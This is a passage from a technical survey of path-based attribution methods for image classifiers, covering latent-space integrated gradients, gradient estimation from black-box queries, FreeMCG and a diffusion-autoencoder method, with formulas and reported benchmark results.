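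| Method | Baseline | Path | Steps that use gradients of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | Black, in Kim and colleagues' tests | Straight line between codes | Scoring |
| LIG | Same scan without disease | Straight line in the disease code | Training the generator, finding the code, scoring |
| MIG | Black or white | Geodesic | Scoring |
| MA-GIG | Black | Guided steps between codes | Choosing the path, scoring |
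| Transport geodesics | Noise image matched to the input | Learned flow | Scoring |

A black-box user could build the paths of EIG, MIG and transport geodesics exactly as published, given a suitable generative model. LIG would need a different way of training the generator, and MA-GIG would need an estimate of the gradients before the path could be built.

### Straight and geodesic latent paths in tests

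Zaher and colleagues tested MIG on photographs of pets and flowers. They passed each dataset through a VAE and trained the classifiers on the reconstructions, so the classifiers had seen the kind of image the VAE makes. This removes one source of error, but it isn't an option for explaining an existing classifier.

Their first measure, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores after a small change to the input. For pets, it was 0.87 for IG and 0.17 for MIG. The second, infidelity, is the squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes under perturbation. It was 7.65 for IG and 1.86 for MIG. The results for flowers were similar. They also tested photographs altered so that IG would produce the attribution map of an unrelated image while the predicted class stayed the same. With ResNet18 and pets, the maps before and after this attack had a structural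 similarity of 0.48 for IG and 0.91 for MIG, where 1 means identical.

These large differences may not come from the geodesic. Zaher and colleagues point out that a VAE removes noise from its input, so small perturbations may disappear during encoding, before the path is built. The attack was also designed against IG, so we don't know how MIG would fare against an attack designed for it. EIG would be a better control, since it uses a latent space without the geodesic, but Zaher and colleagues compare it with MIG only in pictures. In one, the two maps look much alike, which the researchers attribute to the surface being nearly flat between the endpoints.

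Kim and colleagues later ran all these methods on the same classifiers, with a black baseline and 200 steps. They used 370 photographs of pets, 500 of flowers and 500 from ImageNet, and three classifiers for each dataset. The DiffID values for ResNet18 were:

| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| EIG | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.133 |
| MIG | 0.349 | 0.167 | 0.152 |
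| Guided IG | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.254 |
| MA-GIG | 0.464 | 0.239 | 0.271 |

EIG scored below plain IG in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.003 to 0.031. MIG scored below IG in eight of the nine. These results suggest that moving a black-to-photograph path into latent space does not improve the ranking of pixels and may make it slightly worse.

The evidence is weaker for MIG than for EIG because neither test of MIG closely reproduces the original method. Kim and colleagues allowed only two iterations to find each geodesic, which may not be enough, and did not train their classifiers on reconstructions. *FRInGe* (2026) also includes MIG in its comparisons, but it averages gradients instead of integrating them over the segments of the path, as MIG's definition requires.

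### Guiding the path with gradients

Guided IG is designed to avoid parts of pixel space where gradients are large and noisy. At each step it moves only the pixels with the smallest partial derivatives, for example the lowest 10%, towards their final values. But changing a few pixels independently breaks the patterns that make an image realistic. Kim and colleagues prove that a small step of this kind leaves a smooth data manifold unless the part of the step perpendicular to the manifold is very small.

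MA-GIG applies the same idea to latent numbers. It first calculates how sensitive the output is to each of them:

$$g = J_G(z)^\top\,\nabla f(G(z))$$

The method then moves the 5% of latent numbers with the smallest sensitivities towards their values in the input's code, decodes the result, and repeats. One latent number usually affects many pixels in a coordinated way, so the image is more likely to remain plausible.

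MA-GIG had a higher DiffID than IG and Guided IG in all nine combinations, and in eight of them it had the highest of the eight methods tested. Its lead over Guided IG ranged from 0.017 to 0.100. MA-GIG combines a latent path with guidance, and neither does as well alone. EIG, which uses a latent path without guidance, did worse than IG. Guided IG, which uses guidance without a latent space, had a large advantage over IG on ImageNet but an inconsistent one on pets and flowers.

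The decoded images on MA-GIG's path were also closer to the input than the images on Guided IG's path, according to LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance. This is only indirect evidence that the decoded images are realistic, because a path that approaches the input sooner will also have a low LPIPS distance.

The choice of generator made some difference. Kim and colleagues tried four VAEs on ImageNet with ResNet18, and the one with the most accurate reconstructions gave the lowest DiffID, 0.233, compared with 0.254 to 0.264 for the others. A user therefore can't choose a generator by reconstruction error alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that the similarity between the VAE's training data and the images being explained matters more.

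### Separating the path from the baseline

Many of these tests change the baseline and the path together. Dravid and colleagues report that, on brain scans, LIG gave a non-zero score to 21% as many pixels as IG did. However, LIG compared each scan with a healthy version of itself, while IG compared it with a black image. Pixels that are the same in both versions score zero by construction, so the latent path may explain little of the difference.

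They also took the pixels that differed most between the two versions of the scan and replaced them with the scan's average brightness. This lowered the classifier's confidence in a tumour by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.89 for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at an inner layer of the network. However, this test didn't use LIG or any other path.

Zhang and colleagues offer a cleaner separation. Their generative model is a rectified flow, a network $v$ that gives the velocity at which each point should move to turn noise into an image. In training, the network sees a mixture of a noise sample $n$ and a training image $y$, and learns to predict the direction from one to the other by minimising

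$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v\big((1-t)\,n + t\,y,\ t\big) - (y - n) \big\|^2$$

To explain a photograph, the user follows the velocities backwards from it to a noise image, which becomes the baseline. The user then follows them forwards, stores the images along the way, and combines the gradients using the step-by-step sum. Building the path only requires evaluating $v$, without differentiating any model.

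The flow is meant to approximate optimal transport, which moves the noise distribution onto the data distribution with the least average squared speed. The flow matches each photograph with a noise image, but the path between them doesn't stay on the data manifold, because the intermediate images still contain noise. In the ideal case, each path is a straight line through pixel space, and the method is the same as IG with the matched noise image as the baseline.

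Reflow, a second round of training on the flow's own pairs of noise and image, made the attributions more consistent. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the average structural similarity between attribution maps rose from 0.716 to 0.911. Without reflow, two equally good generators may give noticeably different explanations.

The gains in faithfulness were less certain. Zhang and colleagues set pixels to zero in order of their attribution scores, a test in which lower results are better. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the results were 0.670 for IG, 0.456 for the flow and 0.444 for a path from the diffusion sampler DDIM. On the faces of CelebA-HQ, they were 0.188, 0.184 and 0.175. The standard deviations were about 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the faces, much larger than any of these gaps. *Denoising Diffusion Path* also takes its path from a diffusion model, to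 keep the intermediate images closer to the classifier's training data.

Zhang and colleagues then ran IG from the same noise image the flow had found, so that only the path differed. On a subset of CIFAR-10, the two were about equally faithful. IG did slightly better when pixels were removed, and the flow did slightly better when they were inserted. Most of the flow's advantage over ordinary IG therefore seems to come from the baseline. The ImageNet results for ResNet18 support this, since changing IG's baseline raised DiffID by up to 0.147, while replacing its path with EIG's lowered it by 0.003.

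However, the flow's paths were only about 2% longer than the straight lines between their endpoints, so this test could not show much difference between the two kinds of path. A more curved path might have a larger effect, for better or worse. Testing this would require IG and a latent method to start from the same realistic baseline, such as Dravid and colleagues' healthy scans, and to end at the same image.

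## Estimating the missing gradients from queries

A user with black-box access can estimate the gradient of $f$ at an image by querying $f$ on similar images and comparing the outputs. The estimate can replace the true gradient in the step-by-step sum along a path. The main obstacle is the large number of queries needed, because a photograph has many features.

### Finite differences

The simplest estimator changes one feature at a time:

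$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \approx \frac{f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

$x + h\,e_i$ is the image with feature $i$ raised by a small amount $h$. This estimate is a forward difference. A central difference subtracts the output with the feature lowered by $h$ from the output with it raised by $h$, then divides by $2h$.

Forward differences are biased when $f$ curves, with an error of roughly $h/2$ times the second derivative. For the model $x_1^3$ at $x_1 = 0.5$, the true derivative is 0.75, and a forward difference with $h = 0.1$ gives 0.91. A central difference gives 0.76, because the errors on the two sides largely cancel. Reducing $h$ to 0.01 brings the forward difference down to 0.765.

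But $h$ can't be arbitrarily small if the server rounds its scores. With three decimal places, each output may be off by 0.0005, so the difference between two outputs may be off by 0.001. Dividing by $h = 0.01$ gives an error of up to 0.1. The best compromise in this example is $h \approx 0.026$, which leaves a worst-case error of about 0.08, or a tenth of the derivative. A single pixel in a photograph usually matters much less than $x_1$ does here, so changing it by $h$ may not change the rounded score at all.

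A forward difference needs one query for the image itself and one for each feature. The table gives the number of queries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and for a latent code of 512 numbers.

| Queries needed | 150,528 pixel values | 512 latent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Forward differences, one path point | 150,529 | 513 |
| Forward differences, 50 path points | 7,526,450 | 25,650 |
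| Central differences, 50 path points | 15,052,800 | 51,200 |

At ten queries per second, computing forward differences at 50 path points would take almost nine days for the pixels and 43 minutes for the latent code. However, the derivatives with respect to the latent code do not determine the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

### Random directions

Another approach is to change all the features at once, in a random direction, and measure how much the output moves. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, use this approach to find, for example, which changes to a rejected loan application would have led to its acceptance. Their estimator averages over $q$ directions:

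$$\widehat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{d}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\mu u_j) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, each $u_j$ is a random vector of length 1, and $\mu$ is the distance moved. The fraction is the slope of $f$ in the direction $u_j$, and each term is $u_j$ scaled in proportion to that slope. A single direction captures on average only $1/d$ of the gradient, so the formula multiplies by $d$.

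On average, this estimator equals the gradient of a smoothed version of $f$, whose output at $x$ is the mean of $f$ over a ball of radius $\mu$ around $x$. A smaller $\mu$ brings the smoothed function closer to $f$. In Dhurandhar and colleagues' error bound, the smoothing term grows with $\mu^2 d^2$, so images need a much smaller $\mu$ than a loan application with 20 fields.

The variance is a bigger problem. For a linear model, the mean squared error is exactly $(d-1)/q$ times the squared length of the gradient. With $q = d$ directions, the typical error is therefore about as large as the gradient itself, whereas forward differences would recover the gradient exactly with the same number of queries. Reducing the typical error to 10% of the gradient's length takes about $100d$ directions, or 15 million queries per path point for the photograph and about 51,000 for the latent code.

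Random directions have the advantage of working with any number of queries. For a linear model, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/(q+d)}$. With 5,000 directions, this is 0.18 for the photograph and 0.95 for the latent code. A similarity of 0.18 may be enough for an optimiser that takes many small steps, since its errors average out, but the estimate for any individual pixel is unreliable.

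### The likelihood-ratio estimator

The likelihood-ratio estimator adds independent Gaussian noise to every feature and multiplies each noise pattern by the output it produced:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x + \varepsilon_j)\,\varepsilon_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of queries. If brightening a pixel tends to raise the output, the noise on that pixel will be positively correlated with the output, and the pixel will get a positive estimate. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, substitute this estimate for the true gradient in IG and other attribution methods. (This is a different group from the one that developed transport geodesics.)

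They prove, using integration by parts, that the average of the estimator is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The proof assumes that $f$ times the noise density approaches zero far from $x$, which holds for any classifier with bounded scores.

The right-hand side is the average gradient over noisy copies of the image, which may differ from the gradient at the image itself. For $x_1^3$, the average derivative is $3x_1^2 + 3\sigma^2$. At $x_1 = 0.5$ with $\sigma = 0.3$, this is 1.02 instead of 0.75. More queries do not remove this difference. For $x_1 x_2$, the two gradients are equal because the derivatives are linear and the noise averages out.

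A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the bias but increases the variance. Suppose $f$ returned 0.9 for every image. The true gradient would be zero, but each entry of the estimate would vary around zero with a standard deviation of $0.9/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.042 for $\sigma = 0.3$ and 5,000 queries. By comparison, if 150,528 pixel values contributed equally to a rise of 0.9, each would score about 0.000006.

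Querying in mirrored pairs removes this source of noise. The user queries both $x + \varepsilon$ and $x - \varepsilon$ and multiplies $\varepsilon$ by half the difference, so any constant part of the output cancels. But the mean squared error still grows with the dimension $d$. For a linear model and $n$ pairs, it is $(d+1)/n$ times the squared length of the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the variance by adding noise only to a random rectangular block of the image at each query. They prove that the blockwise estimate has a lower variance than one from whole-image noise if each pixel receives noise the same number of times under both methods. But when a block covers a tenth of the image, meeting that condition takes ten times as many queries. If $f$ is roughly linear and its gradient is spread evenly over the image, ten times as many whole-image queries would reduce the variance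 by about as much. The theorem therefore does not show that blocks are better for a fixed number of queries.

### GEEX: estimated gradients along a straight path

GEEX, Cai and Wunder's method, applies the likelihood-ratio estimator along the straight path of IG. A simple version would choose, say, 50 points on the path and make 100 noisy queries at each. The final version draws a new position and a new noise pattern for every query:

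$$\xi_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(x' + \alpha_j(x-x') + \varepsilon_j\big)\,\varepsilon_{j,i}$$

Each $\alpha_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A single query gives a very poor estimate of the gradient at its position, but IG needs only the average gradient along the path. Spreading the queries out covers the path more densely without adding more.

Cai and Wunder use 5,000 queries, half of which add noise patterns to the image and half of which subtract the same patterns. For the photographs in their tests, which contain 268,203 numbers each, that is less than 2% of the queries that forward differences need at a single point. The noise patterns do not depend on the image, so the user can generate them once and reuse them.

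Cai and Wunder argue that the estimated gradient converges to the true one without bias, and that the scores therefore add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' theorem unless $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero. Their argument has a gap in its treatment of curvature. To conclude that all the higher-order terms vanish, they multiply both sides of an inequality by a quantity that can be negative, and a negative value would reverse the inequality.

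With a fixed $\sigma$, the scores instead add up to the change in the average output over noisy copies of the two endpoints. For $x_1^3$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, this total is $1 + 3\sigma^2$ rather than 1. That gives 1.27 for $\sigma = 0.3$, the setting for colour photographs, and 4 for $\sigma = 1$, the setting for small greyscale images. A classifier's output is bounded, so the error can't grow without limit as it does here, but the total may still be wrong. Unlike rules that divide up the observed changes in output, GEEX doesn't constrain its scores to add up to the right total, so completeness is again a useful check.

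For large photographs, Cai and Wunder also blur the noise slightly, so that neighbouring pixels change together. This breaks the assumption of independent noise, and they describe it as a trade-off between usefulness and correctness. If $f$ is roughly linear and the noise has covariance matrix $C$, the average of $f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$ is approximately $C\,\nabla f$. Blurring the noise therefore blurs the estimated gradient, which is partly why the map looks cleaner.

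GEEX uses no generative model, and its queries are noisy blends of the photograph and the baseline. A user could apply the same estimator to the images on a latent path and multiply each gradient estimate by the rate at which the pixels change at that point. The images on the path would be realistic, but the queries would still contain noise that may be absent from the classifier's training data.

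### SIGMA: estimated steps, backpropagated scores

SIGMA, a 2026 method, also combines a path with gradients estimated from queries, and it needs no baseline. Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, start from the photograph and change it step by step until the classifier's confidence in the original class falls below 1%. At each step they choose a pattern $\Delta$ that assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to every pixel at random, and make two queries:

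$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta) - f(x-\epsilon\Delta)}{2\epsilon}\,\Delta$$

They then move the image a short distance in the direction $-\hat g$. This is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a form of the random-direction estimator that uses a central difference and one direction per step. Because the path is random, they average the attributions from seven paths.

These estimates only determine the path. To score the pixels, Henry and colleagues calculate the gradient $g_k$ of the classifier's confidence with respect to every pixel at each step $k$, as other gradient-based methods do, and add up

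$$\sum_k g_k\,\frac{f(x_{k-1}) - f(x_k)}{\sum_i g_{k,i}}$$

These gradients come from backpropagation, so SIGMA needs white-box access and is not a gradient-free method. The paper says that SIGMA does not need access to the model's "internal representation layers", but this means only that the user does not have to select a layer.

A single SPSA estimate could not replace the backpropagated gradient because it cannot rank the pixels. Its entries all have the same absolute value, and their relative signs are the random signs of $\Delta$. A black-box version would have to average many estimates at each step.

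The scoring formula also has a weakness unrelated to access. It divides each gradient by the sum of its entries so that the scores add up to the total drop in confidence, but positive and negative entries can nearly cancel. If a gradient has the entries 5 and −4.9, a confidence drop of only 0.1 gives the two pixels scores of 5 and −4.9. If the entries sum to a negative number, every score for that step changes sign.

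### Paths through distributions

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) replaces the single image at each point of a path with a distribution of inputs. Its method, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad distribution that contains little information about the input and gradually narrows it around the input. It explains the change in the average output. It needs gradients of $f$ for some types of data but not others.

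For images, each pixel value has its own Gaussian distribution. Its mean moves from 0 to the actual value, and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.25, in units that normalise the pixel values. The score of a pixel adds up the effects of changing its mean and its spread:

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial \mu_i}\frac{d\mu_i}{dt} + \frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial \ell_i}\frac{d\ell_i}{dt}\right]dt$$

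Here $\bar f$ is the average output, $\mu_i$ is the mean and $\ell_i$ is the log variance. Murphy and Shrestha write each sample as $\mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$ and differentiate the output through it, using 10 samples at each of 50 steps. This takes 500 gradients of $f$, so the image version requires white-box access.

The table version does not. For a table of house prices, each feature has a distribution over the values that occur in the training data. At first, the weights match how often each value occurs. They then shift towards values close to the observed one. The values themselves never change, so only the weights need differentiating:

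$$\bar f = \sum_m w_m\,f(z_m), \qquad \frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial \tau_i} = \sum_m \frac{\partial w_m}{\partial \tau_i}\,f(z_m)$$

The parameter $\tau_i$ controls how strongly the weights for feature $i$ concentrate around the observed value. Computing the derivative of $\bar f$ requires only outputs of $f$, so the method also works for decision trees and other models that have no useful gradients.

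Suppose, for example, that a model has one yes-or-no feature, which is 0 in half of the training examples and 1 in the input. The model returns 0.2 for 0 and 0.8 for 1. As the weight moves to the observed value, the average output rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the feature scores 0.3. Calculating this score takes two queries, one for each value of the feature.

The method samples each feature independently, so it may combine the floor area of a mansion with the number of rooms in a studio flat. It is also slow, taking about 1.5 seconds per attribution on a dataset of bicycle rentals, compared with a few milliseconds for IG.

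A black-box version for images is possible in principle. The likelihood-ratio method gives the derivative of the average output with respect to each mean as $\mathbb{E}[f(z)(z_i-\mu_i)]/\sigma_i^2$, and a similar formula gives the derivative with respect to the spread. The averaging over noise that biases GEEX would not cause bias here, because the average output is the quantity to explain. The variance would still be high, and Murphy and Shrestha do not test this version. Neither of their versions uses a generator, and independent pixel noise does not produce realistic images.

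### What latent queries leave out

Queries that vary the latent code are both cheaper and more realistic. By the chain rule, they give

$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J^\top\,\nabla f(G(z))$$

where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian, with one column for each latent number. The columns span the directions tangent to the generator's surface, so multiplying by $J^\top$ removes any part of the gradient of $f$ perpendicular to that surface.

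The tangent part can be recovered:

$$\nabla_T f = J\,(J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

This projection requires the columns of $J$ to be linearly independent. If they are not, the user can replace $J(J^\top J)^{-1}$ with the pseudo-inverse of $J^\top$. The user can calculate $J$ by differentiating the generator or comparing decoded images, without querying $f$.

On the parabola $G(z) = (z, z^2)$ at $z = 0.5$, the Jacobian is $(1, 1)$. The models $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^3$ have the gradients $(0.25, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 0)$ there, but both have the latent derivative 0.75. The projection therefore gives $(0.375, 0.375)$ for both. It selects the shortest gradient consistent with the latent queries.

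Multiplying these projected gradients by the speeds of the features and integrating from 0 to 1 gives both models the scores $(0.33, 0.67)$, which add up to 1, as completeness requires. The scores are almost exact for $x_1 x_2$, but this is a coincidence, since the exact scores for $x_1^3$ are $(1, 0)$. With a single latent number, the projection divides each change in output in proportion to the square of each feature's speed, so it is another rule that uses only how the generator moves the features.

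The result also depends on the units. At $z = 0.5$, the two features move equally fast and each gets half the credit. If the second feature were recorded in units ten times smaller, its value would change ten times as fast and it would get $100/101$ of the credit. Pixels all use the same scale, which makes the problem less obvious, but the scores may still depend on which scale is chosen, such as pixel values before or after a brightness correction.

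With 512 latent numbers, the projection uses more information than a single path does. But if the gradient pointed in a random direction, only about 0.3% of its squared length would be tangent to the surface. The fraction may be higher for real gradients, which aren't random, but a black-box user can't measure it from latent queries.

### FreeMCG: realistic neighbours from a diffusion model

*Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024) introduces FreeMCG, which uses a diffusion model to produce realistic variations of the input and measures how the output of the model being explained changes with them. FreeMCG adapts the ensemble Kalman filter, which replaces derivatives with covariances calculated from a group of samples.

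FreeMCG samples around the input. It does not choose a baseline, interpolate between two latent codes or add up effects along a path.

Let $F(x)$ be the list of the classifier's raw scores for all classes, called logits, and let $c$ be the class to explain. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Query the classifier on $x$ and convert the logits to class probabilities $p$.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises.
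3. Run the diffusion network $\epsilon_\theta$ once to predict the noise, and remove it: $\hat x = \big(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The result is a neighbour of $x$.
4. Repeat with fresh noise to obtain $K$ neighbours $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$, and query the classifier on each.
5. Calculate the covariance between the neighbours' pixels and their logits, and combine the classes:

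$$g_{\text{Free}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(x^{(k)} - \bar x\big)\,\big(F(x^{(k)}) - \bar F\big)^\top (e_c - p)$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar F$ are averages over the neighbours, and $e_c$ is a vector with 1 for class $c$ and 0 for the other classes. The result is a weighted sum of difference images. If neighbours with brighter water jets usually have a higher score for "fireboat", the pixels of the jets get positive values.

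The vector $e_c - p$ is the gradient of the log-probability of class $c$ with respect to the logits. In Kim and colleagues' example, the classifier assigns 0.7 to class 1 and 0.1 to each of three others, so the weights are $(0.3, -0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$. Changes that raise the score of class 1 count positively, and those that raise the other scores count negatively. All the weights approach zero as the classifier's confidence approaches 1, so the overall size of the values is hard to compare between photographs.

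The published version of FreeMCG needs the outputs for all classes. A hosted classifier can supply these as probabilities, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant for each image, and this constant cancels when the weights sum to zero. If a service returns only the top class and its probability, such as "fireboat, 0.9", a user could instead calculate the covariance between the pixels and the log-probability of that class. The same mathematics applies, though Kim and colleagues do not test this variant.

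### The two theorems behind FreeMCG

Kim and colleagues' second theorem explains how a covariance can stand in for a gradient. It assumes that the second derivatives of the classifier are bounded and that every neighbour lies within a distance $\delta$ of the average neighbour. Then

$$C_{xF} = C_{xx}\,\nabla F(\bar x)^\top + O(\delta^3)$$

where $C_{xF}$ is the covariance between pixels and logits, and $C_{xx}$ is the covariance of the pixels with each other. To prove this, they approximate the classifier by a straight line around $\bar x$. The error in each logit is of order $\delta^2$, and multiplying it by a pixel difference of at most $\delta$ gives an error of order $\delta^3$. The constant terms drop out because the differences from the average sum to zero. Since $C_{xx}$ is itself of order $\delta^2$, the relative error shrinks only in proportion to $\delta$.

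Combining this result with the weights $e_c - p$ gives $g_{\text{Free}} \approx C_{xx}\,\nabla \log p_c$. FreeMCG therefore estimates the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix of the neighbours.

The first theorem describes the effect of this multiplication. It assumes that the data manifold is flat near $x$ and that all the neighbours lie on it. For any vector $b$,

$$C_{xx}\,b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[(x^{(k)}-\bar x)\cdot b\big]\,(x^{(k)}-\bar x)$$

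This is a weighted sum of differences between realistic images, and each difference is tangent to the manifold. The perpendicular part of the gradient disappears, as it does with latent queries. The tangent part remains, but its component in each direction is scaled by how much the neighbours vary in that direction. The theorem does not imply that FreeMCG recovers the tangent gradient itself.

The two theorems have conflicting requirements for the noise level. The second requires neighbours to be close together, which favours little noise. However, Kim and colleagues found that combining several noise levels was crucial for capturing both fine and coarse details. They used 100 neighbours at each of seven levels, from $t = 100$ to $t = 700$. The covariance grows with the square of the distance between neighbours, so the noisiest levels may dominate the map, even though the approximation is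 least accurate at those levels.

More noise also makes the neighbours less realistic. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and a single denoising step returns roughly their average, which is blurry when the noise is strong. Kim and colleagues argue that a single step is a good approximation at moderate noise levels. Running the full denoising process would give sharper neighbours without more queries of $f$, but they consider it too slow.

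The smoothness assumption is also questionable for the ResNet-50 classifier in their tests, because its ReLU functions have kinks where the second derivative does not exist. The covariance is still well defined, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its accuracy when the neighbours fall on different sides of many kinks.

### From covariance to an attribution map

An explanation takes about 700 queries of $f$, plus 700 runs of the diffusion network. Forward differences would need 196,609 queries at a single point for one of the 256-by-256 photographs in the tests. The method saves queries by ignoring most directions. With 700 neighbours, the result must be a combination of 700 difference images, which span at most 699 dimensions.

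To draw the map, Kim and colleagues average the values over the three colour channels, then take the absolute value. A bright pixel may therefore have supported the predicted class or counted against it. Opposite effects in different colour channels can also cancel when they are averaged.

The attributions do not satisfy completeness, because there is no baseline and so no difference in output for them to add up to. Their units also differ from IG's, since the covariance multiplies a change in output by a change in pixel value. A pixel with twice the attribution of another did not necessarily contribute twice as much to the prediction.

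### Covariance or slope

A user could make the same neighbours and queries and fit a linear model to the results. LIME, a widely used black-box method, fits a linear model to versions of a photograph in which it has switched regions on and off at random. Generated neighbours would replace these artificial images with more realistic ones. If $s$ is the output to explain, such as the log-probability of a class, least squares gives the coefficients

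$$b = C_{xx}^{-1}\,C_{xs}$$

FreeMCG uses the covariance $C_{xs}$ directly, whereas the linear fit also divides out the covariance of the pixels. The linear fit's coefficients estimate how much the output changes per unit change in each feature, regardless of how much that feature varied among the neighbours.

Covariances and linear-fit coefficients can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose the brightness of the fireboat's jets and that of the harbour vary independently among the neighbours, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2. The output rises by 0.8 per unit of jet brightness and by 0.1 per unit of harbour brightness. The covariances are $0.05^2 \times 0.8 = 0.002$ for the jets and $0.2^2 \times 0.1 = 0.004$ for the harbour. FreeMCG therefore gives the harbour twice the value of the jets, while the linear fit gives the jets eight times the coefficient of the harbour.

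FreeMCG's feature ranking depends on what the diffusion model tends to vary, so a different diffusion model could change the ranking even if the classifier stayed the same. When features vary together, even one that the classifier ignores can have a high covariance with the classifier's output. A linear fit can separate such features if they vary independently enough across the neighbours.

With 700 neighbours and 196,608 pixel values, however, $C_{xx}$ has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. One solution is to group the pixels into a few dozen regions, as LIME does. Another is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients:

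$$b_\lambda = (C_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,C_{xs}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ connects the two methods. When $\lambda$ is very large, $b_\lambda$ is approximately $C_{xs}/\lambda$, which ranks the pixels as the covariance does. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the fit approaches the smallest-norm coefficients that match the data, which estimate the gradient along the directions in which the neighbours vary. A small penalty also amplifies errors, because the fit then divides by tiny variances. The covariance is more stable, but its scores still depend on how the neighbours vary.

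On the parabola, with two neighbours at $z = 0.4$ and $z = 0.6$, the covariance between inputs and output is $(0.0076, 0.0076)$ for both $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^3$. The shortest linear fit is $(0.38, 0.38)$ for both, close to the tangent gradient of $(0.375, 0.375)$. Dividing out the covariance of the inputs corrects the scale but cannot restore the part of the gradient perpendicular to the curve.

A linear fit would also be the better choice for a latent path. The user could generate neighbours around each decoded image, fit the coefficients, and multiply them by the pixel changes at that step. With 700 neighbours at each of 50 path points, this would take 35,000 queries. The scores would approximately add up to the change in output, a property called completeness, if the neighbours vary in the direction of the path and the fit is good. The raw covariance would break completeness because it scales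 each direction by a different amount.

FreeMCG can also help produce a baseline. Kim and colleagues use the same covariance, calculated for a different target class, to push an image towards that class step by step, which produces a counterfactual without gradients of $f$. For chest X-rays, they take 18 steps with 100 neighbours per step, or about 1,800 queries. For ImageNet photographs, they use a slower procedure that guides the denoising process, and the classifier assigned the intended class to only 51.5% of the results. A user would therefore need to check the classifier's output for each counterfactual before using it as a baseline.

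## A black-box method built on a diffusion autoencoder

Black-Box Latent Integrated Gradients (BB-LIG) interpolates in a latent space, scores individual pixels and needs only black-box access to the classifier. Bartlomiej Sobieski and Przemysław Biecek introduced it in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, which is mainly about finding counterfactuals. BB-LIG uses a counterfactual as the baseline and the images between the counterfactual and the photograph as the path. The weakest part of the method is its replacement for the gradient, which is the change in output divided by the change in each pixel.

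### Two codes for one image

The generator is a diffusion autoencoder, which Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Diffusion Autoencoders*. The individual numbers in an ordinary diffusion model's latent code have no clear meaning. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder $E$ that compresses the photograph into a short semantic code $z_{\text{sem}}$, usually 512 numbers. The encoder and the denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ learn together. Training adds noise $\varepsilon$ to an image $x$ to produce $x_t$, and minimises

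$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\,t,\,E(x)\big) - \varepsilon\big\|$$

The network predicts the noise more accurately if the code contains information about the clean image, so the encoder learns to supply that information.

*DiffSDA* (2025) describes how the code enters the network. At each noise level $t$, the network adjusts an internal feature map $h$ according to

$$z_s\,\big(t_s\,\mathrm{GroupNorm}(h) + t_b\big)$$

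GroupNorm brings the features to a standard range. A small network computes the scale $t_s$ and shift $t_b$ from $t$, and a linear layer computes $z_s$ from the semantic code. The code therefore strengthens some features and weakens others while the network removes noise.

The user encodes a photograph by first computing $z_{\text{sem}}$ and then running DDIM backwards with $z_{\text{sem}}$ as an extra input to obtain a noise map $z_T$. Decoding the two codes together gives a nearly exact reconstruction, $G(z_{\text{sem}}, z_T)$.

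According to the survey *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024), the semantic code holds the higher-level content, while changing the noise map alone makes only minor differences. In a portrait, the noise map affects details such as earrings and single strands of hair. Moving the semantic code in a fixed direction tends to make the same larger change in every face, such as adding a moustache. Sobieski and Biecek therefore keep the noise map fixed and search only the semantic code.

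### Finding a direction with a proxy network

The search looks for an image $\tilde x$ that lowers the classifier's score for the current class but still resembles the original $x$. It minimises the counterfactual loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde x) = f(\tilde x) + \lambda\,s(x, \tilde x)$$

where $s$ is the perceptual distance LPIPS and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The gradient of this loss would require the gradient of $f$, so Sobieski and Biecek train a proxy network to imitate the loss:

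1. Encode one photograph, called the source image.
2. Add a random vector to its semantic code and decode the result.
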